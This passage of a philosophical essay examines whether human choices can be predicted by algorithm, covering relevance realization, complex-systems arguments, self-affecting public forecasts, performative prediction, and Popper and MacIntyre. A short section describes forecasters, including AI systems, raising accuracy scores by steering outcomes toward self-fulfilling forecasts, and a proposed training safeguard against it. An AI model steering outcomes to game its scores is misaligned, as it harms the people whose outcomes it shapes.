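Before the nurse can apply a rule about pay or travel, she has to decide which facts are relevant. She would include the salary but presumably not the colour of the school's front door. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that every living thing, even a bacterium, faces this task, and that no algorithm can fully capture how they do it.

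Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already fixed the objects, the permitted actions and the goal. They hold that algorithms always operate within small worlds. Organisms live in a large world, where few problems are well defined and any number of features might matter. Organisms must first turn a vague situation into a definite problem, an ability Jaeger and colleagues call "relevance realization".

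An algorithm for this task would apparently have to search through the features that might be relevant. Jaeger and colleagues object that nobody can list those features, because a situation can be divided up in endless ways. Relevant features also have nothing in common that a program could look for. The length of the journey matters to the nurse because her mother is ill, but it might matter to someone else because petrol is expensive. Rules of thumb do not help, because one has to recognise the kind of situation before choosing a rule. If the program treats the choice of features as another search, that search needs its own limits, which require a further search, and so on without end.

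Jaeger and colleagues think that organisms avoid this regress because they have goals of their own. A living cell makes the enzymes that drive its chemistry, and this chemistry supplies the material for more enzymes and for the membrane that holds the cell together. If the cycle stops, the cell dies. Things can therefore be good or bad for the cell itself, whereas a program has only the goals that somebody gave it. They draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computation can completely describe a system that produces itself in this circular way. If he was right, every living cell is a counterexample to the physical Church-Turing thesis.

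The regress resembles the one Dreyfus found in rules, and it can stop in the same way, at how the organism or machine is built. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its receptors respond to some molecules and not to others. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe this as an evolved habit with few alternatives and no reflection. The bacterium does not search a list of features, and a program that imitated it would not need to either. If inherited structure can stop the regress in a bacterium, built or trained structure should be able to stop it in a computer. The computer may still have nothing at stake, which would be a reason to deny that it cares about anything, but not to think that its behaviour must differ.

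The claim that nobody can list all the relevant features is more convincing, but it shows only that we cannot specify in advance what will be relevant. A program needs a fixed set of possible signals, not a list of everything they might mean. Whatever the nurse learns about the school reaches her brain through a limited number of nerve fibres, just as text reaches a language model as a sequence of symbols from a limited set, so neither needs a separate signal for rumours that a school will close.

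Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Gödel, suggesting that if even mathematics cannot be completely formalised, it should not be surprising that the world cannot be either. This is an analogy and not a proof. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but a computer can imitate a process without being able to prove every truth about it.

Rosen's argument is still in dispute. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, calls his work "notoriously opaque" and notes that those who have tried to untangle it disagree about whether it rules out life in software. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* describes a computer simulation of the self-producing network Rosen had in mind. In some runs the network settled into steady activity, and in others it became active and then stopped.

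Rosen's defenders can hold their view even if computers can simulate living things, as Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. By "non-computable" they mean that no step-by-step manipulation of symbols fully characterises the way an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. This could be true even if a program correctly output every choice the nurse would ever make. Jaeger and colleagues make the stronger claim that a simulation will never capture the full range of what an organism can do. But they also accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization in part, and the regress argument does not identify any choice that every program must get wrong. *Realize What Matters* (2026) even turns the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information.

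Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue, on the other side, that any non-algorithmic part of the mind must be very small. They reason that an organism survives only if it responds reliably to its surroundings, that algorithms describe reliable procedures, and that a larger non-algorithmic part would disrupt everything else. But something can be perfectly consistent without being computable, which weakens the argument. For example, no algorithm gives all the correct answers to the halting problem, even though those answers never change.

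They still want scientists to look for a non-algorithmic part, mainly because of agency. They write that if every cognitive process is computable, our experience of deciding what to do must be false. Compatibilists would reject this inference. On Friday, the nurse experiences herself weighing her reasons and then acting on them, and that experience may be accurate even if a program could have done the same.

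### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith do not appeal to any new physics. They hold that the brain obeys physical laws but that nobody can use those laws to build a working copy of it. Their book appeared in a second edition in 2025, with the same core argument as the first. As Landgrebe and Smith (2025) put it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, an AI that equals human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The first edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* sets out the steps, which are in essence these:

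1. The only way to engineer intelligence like that of humans is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So a machine with human-level intelligence is impossible.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because a machine can emulate only what someone can model mathematically, and nobody can model these capacities. They allow that partial emulation is possible, in the way that a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

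A complex system, in the sense used here, has parts that come and go and change their functions. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and small differences can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases can't be used to predict what will happen in a single case over time.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain non-ergodicity with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Someone who starts with 100 pounds has four equally likely results after two rounds, namely 225, 90, 90 and 36 pounds. The average is 110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round, yet three players in four have lost money. The growth that a typical player sees over many rounds is

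√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. An observer who knew only the average over many players would badly misjudge what was going to happen to most of them.

Machine learning has a related weakness. A program that learns from examples is reliable only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose a program learned from thousands of past resignations how nurses respond to job offers. If hospitals then change their shifts, or nurses come to think differently about their work, the program's past accuracy does not guarantee that it will still predict well. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human life is always changing in such ways, so no set of examples is ever adequate.

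The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion, since a few lines of code can model it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. If so, the impossibility must come from other features of complex systems, and not from non-ergodicity alone.

### Exact models, useful models and algorithms

Three claims in this debate are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can build an exact model of a person. The second is that nobody can build a model good enough to be useful. The third is that no algorithm would give the person's choices.

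Landgrebe and Smith make a strong case that no one can exactly simulate a brain in practice. They answer Deutsch by pointing out that an exact simulation would need the initial quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. No one has these data or any prospect of measuring them.

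The critics mostly reply that an exact model is unnecessary. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, argues that it may be impossible to model a particular hurricane well enough to say to the minute when it will reach land, but we can still build a model that behaves as hurricanes generally do. In the same way, a machine could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of anyone. This reply is more useful to someone building intelligent machines than to the nurse's manager, who wants to know what one particular person will do.

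Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, adds that people also get by with incomplete models of the world. A self-driving car need not be provably safe in every situation to be worth having, since human drivers aren't either. It would only need to have fewer serious accidents than they do. Simon similarly doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires, since the best tools they have when a hurricane approaches are imperfect computer models.

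The claim that even a useful model is impossible depends on the third premise of the argument in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport objects that they assert that there cannot be a suitable mathematical method but show only that none is known. Turing's result about the halting problem is a real impossibility proof, because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that an algorithm exists. The book has no comparable proof for brains. Landgrebe and Smith say that the necessary mathematics would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. Saba (2022), in a review, finds much of the book compelling but makes the same objection, that "never" is a very long time.

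Saba also denies that engineers have to model a system before they can build it. A program written in the programming language LISP can change itself while it runs. Saba says that mathematics cannot model the behaviour of such programs, though ordinary computers run them. That is too strong, because the program's text and the rules of the language together are already an exact model. But there is no general method for predicting what such programs will do. That weaker point is enough to answer the second premise of the book's argument, since people can evidently build and run things, such as trained networks, whose behaviour they cannot predict.

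The recent mathematical results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's forecast, in the 2026 essay, that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with an argument that was in no one's training material. They could reply that mathematics is governed by explicit rules, unlike a conversation or a career, and that success there is little evidence of success in an open environment. That is a fair reply, but it would require them to give up their general claim about new sequences.

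Landgrebe and Smith do not make the third claim. They write in the same essay that they do not consider the dynamics of a complex system "uncomputable once known". They claim only that no one can obtain the equations and the starting conditions. Elsewhere they say that processes nobody can model are not computable, but computability in the usual sense does not depend on whether anyone can find the algorithm. So even if they are right about everything else, there may be an algorithm that gives all the nurse's choices.

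There is a general reason to expect that some algorithm could give a person's choices, since a program can store the answers for any finite list of situations. A person lives for a limited time and can tell apart only a limited number of sights, sounds and sensations, so the number of different courses her experience could take is finite, though unimaginably large. No one could write out a table of what she would do after each of them, and it would explain nothing about her. But someone who says that no algorithm could give her choices must mean that none of a reasonable size could, or must be thinking of an idealised chooser with unlimited time.

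## Published forecasts that change what people do

Even if some algorithm can predict every choice people will make, publishing its predictions gives them something new to react to. The chooser in Scriven's proof is contrary, but people who aren't may also change their choices. Someone who prefers a small party may vote for a larger one after reading that the small one has no chance. Someone else may plan to vote for a candidate only to show that he has some support, then decide against it when polls show him ahead. Both change their votes because they learn that they were wrong about what other people would do.

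In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. A forecaster who allows for the reaction will publish a different figure, people will react to that figure instead, and the forecaster will have to correct it again, without end. Two papers from 1954 used the same mathematics to answer this argument. Herbert Simon's "Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions" dealt with polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's "The Predictability of Social Events" dealt with economic forecasts.

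### A forecast that allows for its own effect

A bandwagon effect moves voters towards the candidate who is ahead in the polls, and an underdog effect moves them towards the one who is behind. Herbert Simon argued that a correct published forecast is still possible if the result varies continuously with the forecast, so that a very small change in the published figure never makes the vote jump.

A graph for an election with two candidates shows why. The horizontal axis is the share of the vote that a pollster forecasts for candidate A, and the vertical axis is the share that A receives after everyone has read the forecast. Both axes run from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The voters' response is a curve from the left edge of the graph to the right edge. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the actual share can't be lower, so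 the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 1 and the actual share can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, comes true after people have reacted to it.

With three candidates, a forecast is a set of three shares, and the possible forecasts fill a triangle. Each corner stands for a result in which one candidate gets every vote. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, if a continuous rule takes every point of a solid triangle to a point in the same triangle, at least one point stays where it is. The theorem also holds for the equivalent shapes in any number of dimensions, so it works for any number of candidates.

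Suppose that A's actual share is

f(P) = 0.55 − 0.2(P − 0.5)

where P is the published share. A gets 55 per cent if the pollster forecasts a tie, and loses a fifth of a point for each point that the pollster adds to the forecast. This is an underdog effect. A pollster who publishes 0.55 will see a result of 0.54. The fixed point is where f(P) equals P:

P = 0.65 − 0.2P, so P = 0.65 / 1.2 ≈ 0.542

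The pollster could also find this figure by trial and error. If she publishes 0.60, a new poll of voting intentions gives 0.53. Publishing 0.53 gives 0.544, and publishing 0.544 gives 0.541. Each error is a fifth the size of the one before and in the opposite direction.

Trial and error works here because the voters react weakly. If A instead loses 1.5 points for each point added to the forecast, a pollster who starts from 0.60 gets 0.40, then 0.70, then 0.25. The figures swing more widely each time until they alternate between 0 and 1. Yet 0.52 is still a fixed point, since 0.55 − 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.52. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken the 1954 theorem to mean that a correct forecast is possible if the series of corrected forecasts settles down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". A pollster who knows how the voters respond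 can calculate 0.52 and publish it as the first forecast.

### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but to calculate it, a forecaster must know how people will react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains how demanding this requirement is in Grunberg and Modigliani's model. In the model, the price of a commodity depends on the price suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast and how far suppliers believe it.

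Suppose the price will be 9 − 0.5E pounds, where E is the average price that suppliers expect. The price falls as E rises because suppliers produce more when they expect to earn more. If all suppliers believe the published forecast, the correct forecast is £6. If half of them ignore it and expect last year's price of £4, the correct forecast is £6.40, and publishing £6 would lead to a price of £6.50. The correct forecast, or fixed point, therefore depends on the share of suppliers who believe it, and Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters may never find it.

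Later economists found further limits. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) examines forecasts that guide policy. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, they can fully correct for the reaction, but if the reaction is uncertain, the most accurate forecast is generally biased. In *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), Jordan found that even a well-behaved model economy may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

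Pollsters don't know how voters will respond to a published poll either. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether bandwagon or underdog effects are more common, and the answer may differ between countries and between polls and early results. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concern for fairness, so a single poll might move some voters toward the leader and others toward the underdog.

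*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that what Herbert Simon had to prove was never really mathematical. This is correct for real elections. Brouwer's theorem applies if voters respond to forecasts in a regular and continuous way, but only evidence about voters can show that they do.

### Voters who switch all at once

Votes come in whole numbers, so no real response is perfectly continuous. Small steps do little harm. If adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will be right to within one vote. Large jumps are a bigger problem. Scriven imagined that some of a candidate's supporters change sides the moment a forecast shows him winning. For example:

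f(P) = 0.53 if P is at most 0.5

f(P) = 0.47 if P is more than 0.5

If the pollster forecasts 50 per cent or less, A gets 53 per cent and wins. If she forecasts more than 50 per cent, A gets 47 per cent and loses. On the graph, the response drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so there is no fixed point.

Scriven thought it highly plausible that such jumps sometimes happen, because 50 per cent is where the forecast winner changes. He accepted that they don't rule out a correct forecast if few enough voters switch. If only two voters in a hundred desert A, the result is 51 per cent, and the pollster can correctly publish that figure. A sudden bandwagon can't make every forecast wrong, though Scriven thought it could. If A gets 47 per cent when the forecast is at most 50 per cent and 53 per cent when it is higher, both 47 and 53 per cent are fixed points. The pollster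 can correctly publish either, although A loses in one case and wins in the other.

The counterexample shows that Herbert Simon's result depends on assuming that voters respond continuously, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every election. But a whole electorate is unlikely to react at the same figure, because people read different polls and allow differently for the margin of error. If the fall from 0.53 to 0.47 is spread evenly over forecasts between 0.49 and 0.51, a forecast of 0.50 comes true. The pollster would not reach that forecast by publishing each result as the next forecast, because the response is so steep that each correction would overshoot.

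Scriven also objected that a single rich contrarian could falsify the forecast. The pollster succeeds only by knowing how people would vote without a forecast and how they react to one, neither of which the voters know. The contrarian could pay for a private poll and learn both. But one voter can falsify only a forecast that claims to be exact, because one vote in an electorate of a million is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Many voters acting together could change the result by much more.

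### The Lucas critique

Governments met a similar problem when they used economic models to choose policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data may disappear once a government acts on it, because people's decisions depend on the policies they expect. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds the rate people expected. While people expect 2 per cent inflation, years with 4 per cent inflation have 4 per cent unemployment, and a model fitted to those years seems to show that higher inflation lowers unemployment. If the government then keeps inflation at 4 per cent, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) considers Morgenstern's problem central to this critique. But the critique applies even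 if nobody publishes a forecast, since people only have to notice the policy. Many economists responded by building models from things they hoped policy changes would not affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

### Models that change the data they are judged on

Machine learning researchers study these effects as "performative prediction", meaning prediction that influences its own target (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, *Performative Prediction*). If a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. The bank then judges the model on data that the model helped to produce. Applicants may also change what the bank sees in response to the model, such as their number of credit accounts, without changing how likely they are to repay.

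The usual response is to retrain repeatedly, each time fitting a new model to the new data and putting it to use. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining then gives the same model back, so the model is a fixed point, like the pollster's 0.542. They call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that its own use produces.

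The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same can happen with an exam. Suppose a good forecast encourages strong students, so that their chance of passing is 70 per cent plus a tenth of the amount by which the school's forecast exceeds 50 per cent. The stable forecast is about 72.2 per cent, because that is the share who then pass. If the school forecasts 75 per cent, only 72.5 per cent pass, so the forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2000 instead of 0.2006. The higher forecast makes the students' results a little more certain, which reduces the squared error by more than the exaggeration adds.

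Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The measure of error must be shaped like a smooth bowl, where γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error in the election example, β and γ are equal, so ε has to be less than 1. The pollster's corrections converge for the voters who react weakly, whose ε is 0.2, but not for those who react strongly, whose ε is 1.5.

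If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, much as it would with Scriven's voters.

### Random forecasts, strong influence and small samples

When the result jumps as the forecast passes some value, a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing forecasts at random. With Scriven's voters, the pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50 per cent or a figure just above it. The first leads to a result of 53 per cent and the second to 47 per cent, so over many elections the average forecast and the average result are both about 50 per cent. Perdomo proved that a learning procedure can find such forecasts however people react, provided outcomes stay within fixed limits. The forecasts can also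 be right on average within many groups of cases, if the forecaster chooses the groups beforehand. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

Perdomo concludes that one can always predict social events accurately. This kind of accuracy is weak for an election, because each of the pollster's forecasts is off by about three points and voters can't learn from any of them who will win. It is more useful to a school that makes thousands of forecasts. It also depends on people still reacting to forecasts in the same way, which they may not do once they hear about the coin.

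Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers models that very strongly influence what people do. Suppose a platform displays videos with high forecasts more prominently, so that people watch a video for q + 2P minutes, where q depends on the video's quality and P is the platform's forecast. If q is 10 and the first forecast is 0, retraining produces forecasts of 10, 30, 70 and so on, without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large forecasts. A penalty of the right size divides each new forecast by three, and the forecasts then settle at 10 for this video and at 5 for one with a q of 5. People watch the two videos for 30 and 15 minutes, so the penalty makes retraining converge to forecasts that don't come true. The forecasts still rank the better video first, but Hardt notes that retraining preserves the ranking only if some part of people's behaviour is independent of the model.

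Hardt also offers a shortcut for straight-line responses, which finds the fixed point from three successive forecasts. In the first election the pollster's figures were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.544, changing by −0.07 and then by 0.014. Dividing the second change by the first gives the slope of the response, −0.2. The constant term is 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.65, and dividing it by 1.2 gives the fixed point, 0.542. The same calculation finds 0.52 for the voters who react strongly, even though retraining never converges for them. The pollster doesn't need to know the response beforehand, but she has to publish two wrong forecasts first, and voters must not change how they react in the meantime.

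Forecasters often observe only some of the people their models affect. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, give the example of an app whose developers study its existing users to learn about future ones. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate only among the people the developers can check. Rodemann and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from the world.

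### Accuracy through steering

A forecast at a fixed point is correct, but it may be correct because publishing it led people to behave as predicted. In the sudden bandwagon case, the pollster decides the election by publishing 0.47 or 0.53, and is right either way. Palacio-Vera describes "trackers", who do whatever they expect most others to do, and gives bank runs as an example. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a correct public forecast may be possible even if a correct secret one is not, because the public forecast determines what people expect.

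Something similar has happened in financial markets. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton model. Traders used the model to price options, and it "made itself true" by changing how they traded. Recommendation systems may go further and change what people like.

Forecasters can even improve their accuracy scores by steering outcomes. In an example of Perdomo's, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50 per cent, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50 per cent and slightly more is right on average, with a squared error of about 0.25. One who always forecasts 0 has an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens in 1 per cent of cases. Always forecasting 100 per cent gives the same error, because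 the event then happens in 99 per cent of cases. If the event is a student dropping out of school, the second forecast is as accurate as the first but makes the student almost certain to drop out.

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* proposes a partial safeguard for AI systems that report probabilities, which is to train them to reach a fixed point without optimising which one. The systems would then have no incentive to pick an outcome that suits their own goals. But if there are several fixed points, the one they reach depends on where the procedure starts, not on what is best for the people concerned.

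The nurse's hospital could make its own forecasts come true in this way. Suppose it announces that a third of its nurses will leave within a year, and cancels their training because it expects to lose them. If a third do leave, the forecast was accurate, but this doesn't show how many would have left if the hospital had said nothing and kept the training.

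## Choices that depend on ideas not yet invented

A pollster knows which candidates are standing, and the nurse's manager knows that the nurse can either leave or stay. Someone forecasting the more distant future may not even know what the options will be, because some depend on things nobody has thought of yet.

In 1925, before the discovery of penicillin, for example, a doctor whose patient had blood poisoning from a scratch could clean the wound, drain it or amputate, but had no antibiotic to give. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that bacteria had died near a mould in one of his dishes. A team at Oxford made a drug from the mould and gave it to a patient in 1941. By the 1950s doctors were routinely prescribing penicillin, and parents were deciding whether to take a child with a sore throat to get some. A complete record of the choices doctors made in 1925 would not have included prescribing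 penicillin.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge makes the course of history unpredictable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for theories that claim to find the laws or patterns of history and to foretell its later stages from them. Marx's theory that feudalism must give way to capitalism, and capitalism to socialism, is the best-known example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the argument from Popper's preface. Its steps are roughly these:

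1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that resembles theoretical physics.
5. So historicism cannot achieve its main aim.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

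The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how it would work, that understanding would have been part of what people knew then.

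Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He offered a separate, formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Lloyd's theorem about deciders that answer questions about themselves sets a similar limit. The second step does not depend on indeterminism, although McDonough traces it to Popper's belief that the world is indeterministic. Popper meant his proof to cover calculating machines, which can be deterministic.

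Popper thought his argument left room for some social predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains his distinction between conditional predictions, that one thing will happen if another does, and prophecies, that something will happen unconditionally. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. A forecaster also can't treat a trend as a law, since a trend may stop when the conditions behind it change. An economist can still predict what a tax cut will do under stated conditions. Popper's argument also does little to undermine the manager's prediction about the nurse, because no discovery is likely to change her options by Friday, but it does apply to predictions of what nurses will be choosing between in fifty years.

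### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), a book mainly about modern morality. In a chapter on social science, he asks whether managers and officials have the knowledge that would justify their authority. They would need laws for predicting what people will do, and he thinks social scientists have found none. Social scientists have found only generalisations, such as Oscar Newman's that crime in high-rise buildings increases with height up to thirteen floors and then levels off. Researchers keep these generalisations even when they know of exceptions, and they can't say exactly when the generalisations hold. MacIntyre doesn't regard this as a failure, because he thinks four features of human life prevent anyone from doing much better.

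One reason human choices can't all be predicted is that people invent radically new concepts. MacIntyre borrows an example from Popper in which a man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented it, so no one will invent it later. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and for a radically new idea that amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre says the same about Greek tragedy, Luther's doctrine of justification by faith and quantum mechanics. People may be able to explain such innovations afterwards, even though no one could have predicted them.

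The example leaves some predictions about the wheel possible. The man can no longer predict that someone else will be the first to think of it, but he can predict that most families will be pulling their loads on wheels in fifty years. He can also predict that people in a distant valley, who will never hear of him, will invent it independently, much as Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus. An invention is unpredictable in MacIntyre's sense only to those who do not yet have the idea, and a predictor ahead of its society could have the idea first. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem was new to every mathematician. A system that regularly made such discoveries might forecast some results that people would otherwise reach years later, though it could not state its own next idea before having it. As with contrary choosers, every predictor may have some idea it must miss,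 without any one idea that all predictors must miss.

A forecaster does not always need to state a future idea to predict some of its effects. People can have good reasons to expect an invention that they cannot yet describe, just as they know on the eve of an election that they will soon learn who won. In the early 1900s the German scientist Paul Ehrlich was looking for a "magic bullet", a chemical that would kill germs in the body without harming the patient. He had grounds to tell hospitals to expect such drugs, and one that he had helped to develop, Salvarsan, went on sale in 1910 as a treatment for syphilis. But he could not have told them to expect a drug made from mould. From his general forecast, hospitals could have predicted that fewer people would die of infections, but not that nurses would one day ask patients whether they were allergic to penicillin.

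MacIntyre would probably reply that a magic bullet was not a radically new concept. He says the same of Jules Verne's flying machines, which only combined two familiar ideas, a bird and a machine. But by that standard, the wheel might not be radically new either. Someone who had seen logs roll and had pushed a stick through a hole could describe a wheel as a slice of log that turns on a stick. If most inventions are new combinations of familiar things, as the wheel may be, MacIntyre's argument covers fewer of them than he suggests.

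Describing an invention is also not enough to predict it. A computer could in principle print every possible paragraph of up to a thousand letters, including a description of any invention simple enough to fit. This would not be a forecast, because nothing would distinguish the useful paragraphs from the rest. MacIntyre is interested only in predictions that someone has good reason to make.

MacIntyre also argues from Alonzo Church's theorem that no algorithm can decide for every formula of arithmetic whether it is provable. He imagines a program that studies the state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians, then names some formulas that will be proved within ten years. He calls such a program logically impossible, but Church's theorem does not show that it is. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every formula, and this program has to name only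 some. A program that searches for proofs will sooner or later find some that nobody has written down, and a mathematician who follows the field can often make a good guess about others. Later in the chapter, MacIntyre says he has not proved that people will always be unpredictable. He answers only that he can make nothing of the suggestion that a genius might one day find a theory that predicts them.

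### Unmade decisions, rivals and accidents

The other three sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre describes do not depend on new ideas. One is that people cannot predict decisions they have not yet made. Somebody else might predict those decisions, but the people making them still cannot predict how others will respond to them. For example, if the manager has not decided whether to offer the nurse more money, and her choice depends on the offer, he cannot predict what she will do. MacIntyre thinks that everyone who tries to predict other people is in this position to some extent.

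He considers an apparent exception, a chess player who knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. If the player hears that his twin faced this position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the move his twin made. But unless he knows what that move was, he still can't tell whether he will move the knight or the bishop.

The argument applies only to observers whose unmade decisions affect the person they observe. The nurse's sister has no say over the nurse's pay, so she may be able to predict both the offer and the reply. The manager can also remove the obstacle by making up his own mind on Monday.

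Prediction is harder when people try to anticipate each other and hide their own plans. The nurse may not want the manager to know how little extra money would keep her. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, can often model this guessing, but only if we first know who the players are and what they want. MacIntyre describes a union, an employer and a government negotiating a contract. Some of the union's leaders will soon retire and would like jobs with the employer or the government, and one of the government's representatives may run for office in a district with many union voters. They are playing several games at once, so an observer who knows only about the contract will misread what they do.

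Sometimes nobody can say beforehand what situation people will face or which factors will matter. MacIntyre mentions a board game about the battle of Gettysburg in which a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a much better general, lost. The player knows from the start which units will fight, where, and for how long, while Lee did not know that this was the battle he was about to fight. MacIntyre finds a similar difference in a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War, whose predictions were contradicted by the Tet offensive. The researchers suggested that future studies might include the factors behind the offensive, but MacIntyre objected that a complete list of factors can be made only in hindsight.

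The last source of unpredictability is accident. William III died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo. No plan can allow for every accident of this kind.

These are serious obstacles in practice, but MacIntyre does not claim that any of the three makes prediction logically impossible. They also do not require a gap in the laws of nature. He imagines computers that exchange information, compete and choose between courses of action. Every event inside them would have a complete electronic explanation. Yet they could not predict radically new concepts or their own unmade decisions, they would have to outguess one another, and a power failure could ruin their plans. He adds that people may well be such computers. If so, all four kinds of unpredictability are compatible with choice being algorithmic.

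### What stays predictable

MacIntyre also describes four sources of predictability. First, people coordinate their days, so most of them get up, eat and go to work at about the same times, and they count on others to do so. When Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, with no chance to agree on a place, most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Second, people can use statistical patterns without knowing their causes. MacIntyre says the best guide to how a man in Britain will vote is how his best friend votes. Third, natural conditions such as snowstorms and malnutrition have regular effects. Fourth, society has some causal regularities. In nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain and Germany, for example, a person's social class largely determined how much education was open to them.

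MacIntyre thinks a meaningful life needs both predictability and unpredictability. A nurse could not plan a career if she couldn't rely on schools to open and employers to pay her. But if everyone could predict exactly what she would do, she would be at the mercy of their plans. People therefore try to make others predictable while staying somewhat unpredictable themselves.

MacIntyre draws a similar conclusion about organisations from research by Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker, who found that firms that cope well with change let their staff keep redefining their tasks. A firm that made its staff wholly predictable would therefore work badly. He infers from this that no government could make a whole society predictable, though that is a large step from studies of firms.

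Some of his evidence supports both sides. He cites research by Smyth and Ash on forecasts of economic growth and inflation made for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For growth, people would have done better to assume that the average of the previous ten years would continue than to rely on the forecasts. This counts against the theories behind the forecasts, but it also means that a very simple regularity was of some use.

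### Classifications that change people

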